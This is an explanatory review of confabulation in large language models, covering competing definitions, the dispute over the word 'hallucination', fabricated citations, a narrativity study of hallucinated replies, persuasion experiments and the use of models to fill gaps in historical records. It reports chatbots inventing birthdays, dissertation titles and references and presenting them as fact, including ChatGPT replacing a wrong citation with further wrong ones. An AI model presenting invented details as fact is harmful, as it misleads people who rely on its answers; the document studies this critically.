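# Confabulation in large language models: when invented content is useful and how it spreads

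## What is confabulation in a language model?

Confabulation in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually means filling a gap in its information with a plausible invented detail and presenting it as fact. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

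Longer answers can fail in the same way. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible title for a computer science dissertation, such as "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", along with a different year and university. All the titles and years were wrong.

Most researchers call confabulation in language models "hallucination". Many psychiatrists and philosophers object to that word, and some of them also object to "confabulation". People who use "confabulation" do not all mean the same thing by it. Knowing how a model produces text makes these disagreements easier to understand.

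### How a model produces an answer

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that chatbots can choose at random among the most probable tokens, instead of always picking the top one, because this better imitates the variety of human writing. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token.

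That is how one question can produce three different dates. Suppose a model had no information about a birthday and spread its probability evenly over 365 days. It would be right about once in 365 tries, and two tries would almost never agree. The loop produces true and invented dates by the same steps, none of which compares the date with a register of births. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming the word-by-word procedure, though, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. They trace the errors to the way training fits a model to text and then rewards guessing.

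A model's context is all the text it reads before it writes. In a chat, the software normally feeds the earlier conversation back in with each new question, including the model's own answers. If 15-06 appears in the second exchange, it is part of the text the model uses to compute its tenth answer, with no mark to show whether anything supported it.

Many systems also put documents into the context, usually through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In advance, software splits a collection of documents, the corpus, into short passages called chunks. A separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, measures how close it is to each stored one (often by the cosine of the angle between them), and copies the closest few chunks into the context. The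 model then writes its answer token by token as before. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) points out that RAG does not alter the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Because the software selects chunks by similarity and does not check whether they are true, a chunk with the wrong birthday for Kalai would score about as well as one with the right birthday.

### One word, three meanings

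The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) defines confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in memory. People who confabulate do not intend to deceive and typically believe what they are saying. Doctors see it most in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a post on a University of Nevada, Las Vegas faculty site, contrasts it with amnesia, in which the patient loses memory but does not try to fill the gap. According to the post, a request for specific information can provoke a confabulation, much as a user's prompt does, while other confabulations arise spontaneously as a person talks.

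When applied to language models, the most common sense of confabulation retains the idea of filling gaps but not the reference to memory. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommended this sense to medical readers, describing a model that reconstructs details from learned patterns and context, gets them wrong, and gives no sign of the error. De Boer and colleagues exclude errors that the model learned from its training text, because in those cases it had no gap to fill.

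In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The researchers exclude "lies" in pursuit of a reward, systematic failures of reasoning, and errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data. They think it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms together. This narrower definition lets them detect confabulations by sampling several answers and checking whether the meaning stays the same.

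In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define the word more broadly, as a narrative impulse. This is a tendency to arrange the information at hand into a self-consistent story, which yields fictional but plausible detail when the information runs short. Falsehood is a by-product of this tendency, which could also be at work in a coherent answer that is entirely true, so the definition describes a disposition rather than a class of wrong outputs. In their measurements, however, they apply the word to responses that existing datasets label as hallucinated. On average, these responses read more like stories than the truthful ones do.

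The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 produced are confabulations in the common sense, because they fill a gap, and in Farquhar's, because they vary from one attempt to the next. They fit Sui's sense poorly, because a day and month is hardly a story. If the model had put nearly all its probability on 01-01, a date people often enter on forms when they do not know the real one, almost every attempt would return 1 January. That answer would be just as invented and unsupported, but Farquhar's definition would exclude it because it would no longer be arbitrary.

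Later papers have not settled on a definition. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) notes that even "hallucination" has no universally accepted definition, and follows Farquhar in separating errors that vary from errors that stay constant. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines two of the senses: the model answers without sufficient knowledge, and its answers are therefore arbitrary or inconsistent. The imagined 1 January answer suggests that the second may not always follow from the first.

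From here on, hallucination means output presented as fact that neither the model's sources nor the world supports. Confabulation means a hallucination that fills a gap in knowledge with a plausible invented detail.

### The dispute over the name

Critics of the term "hallucination" usually object that it implies perception. A person who hallucinates sees or hears something with no outside stimulus, and Smith and colleagues object that a language model has no sensory experience to go wrong. Pantsar and Fabry add that a chatbot's mistakes occur in producing language, not in perceiving, as hallucinations do. De Boer and colleagues find the comparison with hearing voices more fitting for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes insert words when nobody has spoken, though only as a description of behaviour.

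According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the computing researcher Kristoffer Nielbo consider the "hallucination" metaphor imprecise and potentially stigmatising to patients, and prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) share the concern about stigma in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* and propose "AI misinformation".

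Still, Farquhar and colleagues think the term spread because it points to something real. They also note that in machine learning it first referred to filling in ungrounded details, which some researchers did as a deliberate strategy and others treated as a reliability problem.

Unlike "hallucination", "confabulation" does not refer to the senses, but it is also borrowed from psychiatry, and Pantsar and Fabry reject both terms. They argue that psychiatrists and philosophers use "confabulation" in several senses, which makes it poorly suited to explaining anything else. If the term is narrowed to false memories, it requires a personal past that someone seems to remember, and a chatbot has none. People who confabulate are also trying, largely without knowing it, to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. These objections count against the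 view that models confabulate as patients do, but they have less force against de Boer and colleagues, who see a similarity in observable behaviour but call the underlying mechanisms fundamentally different, or against Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), who treat such parallels only as explanatory analogies in *Hallucinations in LLMs*.

In the editorial *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023), the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, used harsher terms, calling the chatbot's false outputs fabrications and falsifications. The US Office of Research Integrity uses these terms for making up data and for misrepresenting it. Emsley had been planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic treatment, and ChatGPT suggested looking at the thalamus. Asked for supporting literature, it gave five references. One was a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus, and three of the other four were impossible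 to trace. When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the incorrect references, it apologized and gave a replacement, which was also wrong, as was the next. The editorial concedes that "confabulations" would be the better description if one assumes no malicious intent.

The remaining candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article by philosophers who proposed the term for chatbots, argues that these systems cannot care about truth and therefore produce bullshit even when the output is correct. Pantsar and Fabry, discussing the proposal as Hicks and colleagues developed it, report a distinction between hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the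 audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit, which is not. Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

The choice of word matters in practice because each one suggests a different account of what went wrong, and so a different repair.

| Word | What it suggests about intent | The remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | None; the system misperceives a world it normally tracks | Better input, such as a connection to real sources |
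| Confabulation | None; something was missing and nothing caught the invention | Supply the missing information, let the model decline, or add an outside check |
| Fabrication, falsification | The vocabulary of research misconduct, so somebody is answerable | Verify every reference; Emsley advises against using ChatGPT for scientific writing at all |
| Bullshit | Indifference to truth, in correct answers as well as wrong ones | Rely on no output unchecked, and hold users and programmers responsible |

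"Bullshit" is the best warning for users because it does not imply that the model is usually reliable. It is less useful for studying errors, because if every output is bullshit, the word cannot distinguish 15-06 from the correct date. "Confabulation" does distinguish them, and it also distinguishes an invented date from one the model copied from a faulty source. Those two errors need different fixes, which is a better reason to keep the word than any resemblance between the model and a patient who confabulates.

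### Missing sources and misreported ones

A claim is grounded when its source exists and supports it. A claim can therefore be ungrounded in two ways, and Emsley encountered both in one sitting. The papers cited in the untraceable references apparently did not exist. Emsley also asked ChatGPT about familiar published studies, including Emsley's own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong because they attributed content to real papers that did not contain it.

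Researchers have mostly counted citations to sources that do not exist, which are easier to detect. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) defines a fabricated citation as one that matches no actual scholarly work, and checks 636 citations from 84 generated documents. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) uses "fabrication" for creating a source that does not exist and "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with its input, its cited sources or verifiable information.

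The line between invented and real references is not always sharp. Emsley cites a test in which ChatGPT generated 35 citations. Only two were real, 12 resembled actual papers, and 21 were plausible mixtures of several. In another test, of 115 references in generated medical articles, 47% were fabricated, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were both real and accurate. Checking only whether each reference existed would have passed more than half of the 115, and most of those were inaccurate. These figures come from 2023 chatbots and are weak evidence of current error rates.

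A reader can detect a nonexistent source by searching an index for it, but has to open the document and compare it with the claim to detect a misreported one. RAG helps mainly with nonexistent sources, because each chunk in the context comes from a document in the corpus. The model can still misstate the chunk's content. The document may also be wrong, in which case an answer that repeats it faithfully is grounded but false.

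Some researchers, including Sui and colleagues, argue that confabulation can be useful because a model's tendency to invent details is closely tied to its ability to produce coherent stories and new ideas. Others emphasize what happens when a later answer, another program or a retrieval system reuses an invented detail as established fact.

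## Are hallucinated answers richer as stories than true ones?

On average they are, at least in the three collections of dialogue that Sui and colleagues measured, although in one of the three the gap is very small. They use the finding to defend confabulation as a possible resource. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. Hallucinated text is more story-like than true text.
2. Story-like text tends to be more coherent.
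3. People use stories to understand the world, explain themselves and communicate with others.
4. Removing confabulation from language models could therefore remove something valuable.

Sui and colleagues do not deny that invented claims cause harm in law, medicine or finance, but they object to treating every hallucination as worthless. They measured the links between hallucination, story-likeness and coherence themselves, and drew their arguments for the human value of stories from literary theory, psychology and medicine.

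### How they scored the text

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) reworked an older set of conversations called Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person asks about a topic and another, the wizard, answers using a short passage from Wikipedia. Paid annotators marked whether the passage supported each of the wizard's replies and rewrote those it did not support. Sui and colleagues scored 21,445 of the original replies.

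BEGIN is much smaller, with 2,397 replies, some by people and some by language models. Sui and colleagues credit it to *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), a related study by many of the same researchers in which two linguists labeled replies in the same way. The remaining collection, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), pairs true answers with false ones that ChatGPT wrote on request. Sui and colleagues used its 10,000 dialogue pairs.

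Sui and colleagues scored narrativity by training ELECTRA, a language-processing network, to recognise stories. They trained it on 502 Reddit posts and comments that Antoniak, Mire and colleagues (2023) had labelled by hand for *Where Do People Tell Stories Online?*. The labels counted as a story any sequence of connected events involving one or more people, even if it took up one sentence. A text's narrativity score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that ELECTRA assigns to it containing a story. On Reddit text, the classifiers Sui and colleagues tried ranked a random story above a random non-story about 83 to 85% of the time.

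The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is a story. A one-line anecdote that is plainly a story can therefore score higher than a long, rich narrative that is harder to classify. Confidence is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for how story-like a text is.

For coherence they used DEAM, another trained network, whose developers taught it to tell sensible conversations from versions with their meaning deliberately disturbed.

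### How big the gap is

The means in the table come from Sui and colleagues. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of the scores puts the three collections on a common scale. The last column gives the chance that a random hallucinated reply scores higher than a random true one, assuming that scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

| Collection | Mean narrativity, hallucinated | Mean narrativity, true | Gap in standard deviations | Chance that the hallucinated reply scores higher |
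|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 65% |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 64% |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 53% |

The gaps in FaithDial and BEGIN are moderate. HaluEval shows hardly any gap. Its median scores are 0.669 for hallucinated replies and 0.664 for true ones, and at the 75th percentile the true replies score higher, 0.768 against 0.759.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a reply carries a hallucination label from its narrativity score *x*:

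P(hallucination label) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631*x*))

The formula gives a reply with a narrativity of 0.5 about a 66% chance of being labelled hallucinated, and a reply with a narrativity of 0.7 about 69%. That is a small change, since a step of 0.2 is larger than the standard deviation in any of the three collections. Going from the lowest possible score to the highest only raises the estimate from 59% to 73%. About 68% of the replies in the regression carry the label, because Sui and colleagues counted partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. The estimate never drops below 50%, so anyone using the formula to sort replies would label them all hallucinated.

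The regression may understate the link between narrativity and hallucination in FaithDial and BEGIN. Sui and colleagues describe it as covering those two collections, but its 43,842 observations equal the total for those two plus HaluEval. HaluEval has higher average narrativity than FaithDial (about 0.65 against 0.60) but a smaller share of hallucinated replies (half against 87%), so mixing them flattens the slope. A separate regression for each collection would have been more informative.

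The link to coherence is even weaker. In a regression on 65,287 texts, narrativity predicted coherence with a pseudo R-squared of 0.004, so it explained roughly 0.4% of the variation. If the regression was a logit, as is usual, raising narrativity from 0.5 to 0.7 increases predicted coherence from about 0.65 to 0.67. The result is statistically significant, but almost any association would be with that many texts.

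Sui and colleagues go further in the abstract, saying that hallucinated outputs are more coherent than true ones. Their published tables show that hallucinated text is somewhat more story-like and that story-like text is very slightly more coherent, but they don't directly compare the coherence of hallucinated and true outputs. If A correlates positively with B, and B with C, then A is guaranteed to correlate positively with C only when the squares of those two correlations add up to more than 1. Here they add up to less than 0.1, so hallucinated replies could well be less coherent than true ones.

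### Whose hallucinations are these?

People wrote the FaithDial replies. When one participant said they were terrified of sharks and asked whether the wizard surfed, the wizard answered "I absolutely love to surf" and added a phrase from Wikipedia about riding the face of a wave. The annotators labelled this a partial hallucination because nothing in the passage said that the wizard surfs, though the wizard may well have been telling the truth.

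The annotators used that label because Dziri and colleagues' scheme counts a reply as a hallucination if the passage does not support it, even if the reply is true. This includes personal opinions, feelings and experiences. Such disclosures made up about 51% of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, and 56% and 62% in two similar collections. Many of them are not hallucinations in the sense set out in the previous section.

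People talking about themselves also tend to tell stories. Antoniak and colleagues compared story passages on Reddit with texts that contained no story. "I", "me" and "my" were much more common in the stories (by 1.05 standard deviations), as was the past tense (by 1.74). A classifier trained on those posts is likely to give a high score to someone reminiscing about surfing, and the same reminiscence counts as a hallucination under the annotation rule. That overlap could explain much of the gap in FaithDial, even if falsehood and storytelling have no special connection. Sui and colleagues could test this by leaving out the self-disclosing replies and measuring the remaining gap.

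BEGIN does contain mistakes that models made without being asked to, but the models are old: GPT-2, from 2019, and two systems called DoHA and CTRL. Dziri and colleagues had trained all three on the human conversations, so they learned to chat as the wizards did. When GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated, they produced mainly personal disclosures, and more of them than people did. CTRL, whose training discouraged pronouns, tended to produce unsupported statements of fact instead. Sui and colleagues do not report narrativity scores separately for people and models, or for each model.

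Two replies in Dziri and colleagues' FaithDial paper show how much training can change this kind of error. Asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, a model trained on the original conversations said it was a nurse and found hospital work tiring. A version trained on the corrected conversations said it was a bot and could not be a paramedic, then explained what paramedics do. The first reply is a confabulation by any definition, and a good example of the story-like detail that interests Sui and colleagues. It also seems to imitate how people in the training data talked.

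HaluEval's false replies come from a more recent model, ChatGPT, but Li and colleagues asked for them. They gave ChatGPT a conversation and the true reply, and told it to write a plausible false one. ChatGPT did this twice for each item, then chose the more convincing version. In one of the worked examples, the false reply names Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight* and is otherwise unchanged. Of the 10,000 false dialogue replies, 8,330 follow this pattern of swapping in a similar name. Changing a name doesn't change the story, so a gap of only 0.11 standard deviations is about what one would expect. Even that gap may exist because ChatGPT wrote the false replies, while the true ones came from an existing dataset.

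The evidence is reasonably good that replies labelled as hallucinations in FaithDial and BEGIN are more story-like than the rest. The evidence that current chatbots become more story-like when they make things up unprompted is much weaker. HaluEval includes material for a better test, which Sui and colleagues did not use. It contains 5,000 answers that ChatGPT gave to ordinary requests, and human labellers marked 977 of them as containing hallucinations. Scoring those answers would compare true and false text from the same model. The test would still be limited, because Li and colleagues kept only requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied widely, and the model dates from 2023.

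### Could length explain it?

False answers are often longer than true ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found a similar pattern in HaluEval. The paper also tested how well the average length of several answers to the same question detects hallucinations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, average length scored 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.73 for Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy. The paper counted refusals as hallucinations, which makes the comparison slightly less clear.

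Newer studies also find more hallucination in longer responses. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports a correlation of 0.47 between length and hallucination.

A longer reply also has more room for two connected events, which is all that Antoniak and colleagues required of a story. Sui and colleagues report no control for length, so some of the narrativity gap may be due to length. It is hard to guess how much, because the classifier learned from Reddit texts of 100 to 500 tokens, whereas the corrected FaithDial replies average about 20, and it may score such short texts differently.

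Controlling for length would not be straightforward, either. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models write more when they are wrong partly because they add context to keep the answer coherent, which is close to the narrative impulse that Sui and colleagues have in mind. If they are right, the impulse is partly expressed through length, and controlling for length would hide some of what they want to measure. Comparing true and false answers of similar length, and then examining what the extra words add in the longer ones, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

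### Does being story-like make an answer valuable?

Even if the gap were large and held for modern chatbots, Sui and colleagues would still have to show that readers gain something from it. For this they draw on the narrative paradigm, a theory that Walter Fisher proposed in 1984. According to Fisher, people communicate mainly through stories rather than formal argument, and they judge a story by its narrative coherence (whether its parts fit together) and its narrative fidelity (whether it matches what they already know and have lived through).

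Scholars of cognitive narratology, who study how stories and the mind interact, argue that stories let people try out situations that never happened and so refine their understanding of the world. In medicine, telling the story of an illness can help patients regain a sense of control, and doctors who listen may come to see the patient as a whole person.

These good reasons to value stories do not carry over easily to a chatbot's errors. The patient benefits from telling a story about something that really happened, and a novel's readers know that it is invented. A reader who asks a chatbot a factual question wants the truth and has no sign that part of a confabulated answer is made up.

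True answers can also score as high on narrativity as hallucinated ones. True replies in HaluEval have a mean narrativity of 0.638, compared with 0.620 for hallucinated replies in FaithDial, though the comparison is rough because the two collections differ in subject and style. To support the conclusion that removing confabulation has a downside, Sui and colleagues would need evidence that models become worse at telling stories when they make fewer errors.

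FaithDial provides some evidence, most of which links fewer hallucinations to more engaging replies. Dziri and colleagues trained T5 separately on the original conversations and on corrected versions, then asked people to rate the replies. Training on the corrected conversations cut hallucinations from 55.8% of replies to 23.2% and raised engagement ratings from 1.72 to 2.33 out of 4. However, raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so the study does not compare how engaging hallucinated and faithful replies are. On a different collection, TopicalChat, the model trained on corrected conversations scored lower for engagement than one trained on TopicalChat itself, 2.20 against 2.56.

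Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim narrativity causes coherence. They also say experiments with people are needed to establish whether users get more from a story-like confabulation than from a plain true answer, and they plan to run some. Their paper is best read as a hypothesis about value, motivated by a modest statistical association.

### Stories can also make a falsehood convincing

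Sui and colleagues mention that compelling stories tend to persuade people better than structured arguments do, particularly about health. They count this as a benefit of narrative, but it is one only if the story is true or harmless. If a chatbot invented a patient who recovered after doubling a dose, the story's vividness would make it more dangerous. Fisher's two tests would not catch it, because a false story can be consistent and fit everything the listener already believes.

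How much stories help persuade people depends on the setting. Antoniak and colleagues studied r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a point to anyone who changes their mind. Comments containing stories did relatively well in debates about legalising drugs but relatively badly in those about social norms, even though people told plenty of stories there.

Large experiments with chatbots suggest that many specific claims persuade better than a story. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers gave the models one of eight prompts, including one for storytelling and a basic one to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt to supply facts and evidence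 was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, about 2.3 points more than the basic prompt's 8.34. None of the other strategies, including storytelling, gained more than 1.37 points over the basic prompt.

Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the claims did not have to be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of accurate claims a persuader made predicted success less well than the total number.

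In these political conversations, the models were trying to persuade people, which is a different situation from someone asking a chatbot for a person's birthday. Still, the results suggest that invented names, dates and figures persuade whether or not they form a story. The false references that Emsley received from ChatGPT did not form one.

### How readers respond to fluent false answers

Several recent studies test whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, with discouraging results. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw two retrieval-based answers to the same question and did not always trust the objectively better one.

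*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the problem more directly, using the share of accepted answers that are wrong as its false trust rate. People accepted more answers overall when they were shown the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. One type of explanation produced much more false trust than the other conditions, while explanations that gave both the merits and the demerits of an answer produced the least. This suggests that a coherent case for an answer can mislead users, and that adding the case against it may be a better remedy than making the text plainer.

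Corrections can fail too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested responses in which a model objects to a false statement in the user's message. Most forms of objection did not reliably show readers that the statement was wrong. The falsehoods came from the prompt, not the model, but a mild caveat in a fluent, confabulated answer may also do little good.

None of these studies varied how story-like the answers were, so they cannot show whether narrativity itself helps or misleads readers. Testing this would require four versions of each answer: true and story-like, true and plain, false and story-like, and false and plain. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) already uses part of this design, giving readers true and false answers generated from the same questions so that topic cannot explain the difference. Researchers could add story-like and plain versions of each, matched for length,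 and measure what readers understood, what they believed and what they remembered a week later. Sui and colleagues' hypothesis would gain support if readers understood more from the false stories than from the plain true answers without believing the invented parts. If the true stories worked just as well, the benefit would come from the storytelling, and there would be no reason to keep the errors.

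## Can a model usefully fill gaps in the historical record?

A model can sometimes propose an event that resembles what really happened, but if no record of the real event survives, nobody can tell from the proposal alone whether it is right. The main evidence comes from *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Three of its four authors also worked on the 2024 study by Sui and colleagues that linked hallucination to storytelling. The newer paper uses invented content to suggest what is missing from the recorded lives of people whom archives neglected. The idea and most of the name come from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies.

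### Hartman's critical fabulation

In 1792 John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, stood trial for murdering two girls. The ship's surgeon testified that Kimber had flogged one of them severely for several days. The trial record contains little about the other girl beyond a name, Venus, and a remark that she had the pox. The jury acquitted Kimber of both murders.

In *Venus in Two Acts*, Hartman (2008) uses the case to show what the archive of Atlantic slavery omits. Traders, captains, surgeons and overseers wrote most of the documents she draws on, and they recorded enslaved people mainly as property or bodies. According to Hartman, there is no surviving autobiography by a woman who endured the Middle Passage, the voyage that took captives from Africa to the Americas.

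Hartman calls her way of writing about such people critical fabulation. In narrative theory, a fabula is the series of events that a story is made from. Hartman starts from archival research, then rearranges those events and retells them from competing points of view to unsettle the official account and imagine what might have happened. She marks the speculation by writing in the subjunctive. In one passage, she imagines that Venus could have comforted the other girl as she died. Hartman then withdraws the scene, admits she had wanted to console herself, and leaves the girls as she found them.

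Sui and colleagues conclude from this that speculation must never pass for fact. Hartman's method also requires "the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure", so that readers understand that Venus's life cannot be recovered. A test that rewards a model for filling a gap is therefore an odd way to apply her method, even if everyone labels the result as speculation.

### How the test works

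In critical confabulation, a model proposes what might be missing and a scholar works with the proposals. The full version would also involve finding gaps nobody has noticed. Sui and colleagues tested only the easier part, filling gaps whose position is known.

They used the Black Writing and Thought Collection, 20,686 documents dating from the early 1700s to modern times. A model that had read these documents in training might remember a missing event instead of working it out. To rule this out, they built their main experiments around OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public, and checked that text in three stages:

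1. They searched it for every sentence in the collection and discarded any document with 100 or more matches, about a fifth of the total.
2. They gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of 500 discarded and 500 retained documents and had it continue each one. Its continuations were slightly closer to the real text for the discarded documents (an average similarity of 0.301, against 0.278), which is what one would expect if it had seen them before.
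3. They listed people who appeared in at least three retained documents but were not prominent in the collection, and kept those whose names turned up fewer than 100 times in the training text. After removing people with only trivial mentions, they had 156.

The audit was thorough, but a document with 99 matching sentences would pass its cut-off of 100, so passing documents may still have been seen, though rarely. The audit also covers only OLMo-2. OpenAI's GPT-5-chat got the highest score, but outsiders cannot search its training data. Sui and colleagues found no significant difference overall between OLMo-2 and unaudited models of similar general ability, but GPT-5-chat was not part of that comparison.

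To build the timelines, another OpenAI model, o3, read every retained document about a person and summarized each event in one sentence. Half of the timelines had six events or fewer. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct, but only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

For each test, software hid one event but left its date. The model read the rest of the timeline and wrote a sentence to fill the gap. A separate network turned the model's sentence and the original into embeddings designed to capture the storyline rather than the topic. The model's sentence counted as correct if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was at least about 0.73.

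Sui and colleagues chose that cut-off to best match the judgments of one undergraduate history major, who marked a sample of proposals as similar to the true event or different from it. The student was told to accept a proposal that captured the gist, and to judge similarity between the two stories rather than historical accuracy. Agreement reached 0.805 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but this figure is slightly inflated because they measured it on the same marks they used to choose the cut-off.

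### What the models got right

GPT-5-chat reached 59.7% with its best prompt, and most models stayed below 50%. Telling a model what type of event was missing usually added 2 to 10 percentage points. Some types were much easier than others:

| Type of event | What it covers | Proposals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Jobs, titles and appointments | 44.8% |
| Relational | Work and ties with other people | 41.4% |
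| Agentive | Things the person did | 37.8% |
| Observational | Things the person witnessed or reported | 36.2% |
| Cognitive | Beliefs, opinions and changes of mind | 24.9% |

The events around a person often contain traces of their job but may contain none of a change of mind. This seriously weakens a model as a tool for recovering neglected lives, because official records often leave out what a person thought.

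The models also tended to fail on the same events. The share of events that at least 15 of the 19 models missed was 38.5%, and the share that all 19 got right was only 2.2%. Asking a second or third model would therefore often not help with an event that the first one had missed.

In the main runs, the software always picked the most probable token. When Sui and colleagues repeated the test on ten models with random sampling, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points at a low temperature, 0.8 at a medium one and 2.3 at a high one. So it seems possible to generate several different proposals for the same gap with little loss of accuracy. But the researchers scored proposals one at a time, so their results do not show how often a set of five would include a good one.

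It is hard to judge how impressive these scores are because Sui and colleagues do not report how often a stock sentence, or an event from someone else's timeline, would pass. Worryingly, GPT-5-chat still scored 41.7% when given the event type and a prompt, borrowed from HaluEval, that asked for a plausible but false answer. The model was not given the true event, so it may have matched some by chance, or it may not have followed the instruction. The score could also mean that the cut-off accepts many sentences that are wrong in substance. Testing deliberately irrelevant sentences would help to settle this.

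Newer models have replaced all of those in the test, and nobody seems to have published a rerun. The closest recent work, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can answer questions as a particular kind of writer would have between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. None of the models was fully persuasive, though Underwood and colleagues see progress. Models that reason before answering could usually recognize that their own poor answers were weak when they saw them beside better ones, so having a model review its proposals might help.

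*Chronologic* also has a better way of scoring answers when more than one would be acceptable than Sui and colleagues, who compared each proposal with a single sentence. For 80 questions, the *Chronologic* researchers found several genuine historical answers, held one back, and scored it as if a model had written it, to learn how much real answers differ from one another. However, *Chronologic* mostly measures whether an answer suits its period and point of view, and an answer can do that without being true of any particular person.

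### A similar event is not the true event

Here is a timeline for Hattie Coles, an invented schoolteacher:

- 1898: Coles begins teaching at a one-room school in Georgia.
- 1903: Coles tells a church meeting that Black teachers deserve equal pay.
- 1906: (hidden)
- 1909: Coles opens a boarding house for students in Chicago.

Suppose the hidden sentence is "Coles resigns in protest at a pay cut and moves to Chicago". A model proposes "Coles moves to Chicago to teach at a larger school". This would probably pass because the person, the year and the move all match, even though it omits the protest and invents a job. Another model proposes "The school board dismisses Coles for her speech about pay". This is closer to the real dispute but might well fail, because it says she was dismissed rather than resigned and leaves out the move. All three sentences fit the surviving events, so the timeline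 can't be used to choose between them.

Other studies also find that models infer the kind of event better than its details. *LifeSentence* (2026) trained a model on surveys that follow people over many years. When the researchers deleted an event from someone's history, the model named its type correctly 83.0% of the time but misdated it by an average of 3.5 years. Underwood and colleagues gave four models passages from old books with a name removed, choosing names that were fictional or too obscure to infer. The models recovered none of the names in 240 attempts. The researchers were checking for memorization, but the result also illustrates that models cannot infer a detail from context that does not determine it.

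A historian who chooses the most coherent of several proposals for a gap could easily pass over the most accurate one, because a proposal can read well without being close to the original. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and Wikipedia articles and had 20 models fill the gaps. With a brief instruction, the small model Gemma-2-2B received the highest quality rating, 4.02 out of 5, from another model acting as judge. Mistral-small's text was closest to the missing sentences but scored only 3.69.

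In the Coles example, we can check the model's answer against the hidden sentence, but a real gap in the record has no hidden sentence to check against. GPT-5-chat's 59.7% is an average over events whose answers are known. If it carried over to 100 real gaps, about 60 of the model's proposals would resemble what happened, but we could not tell from the score which 60.

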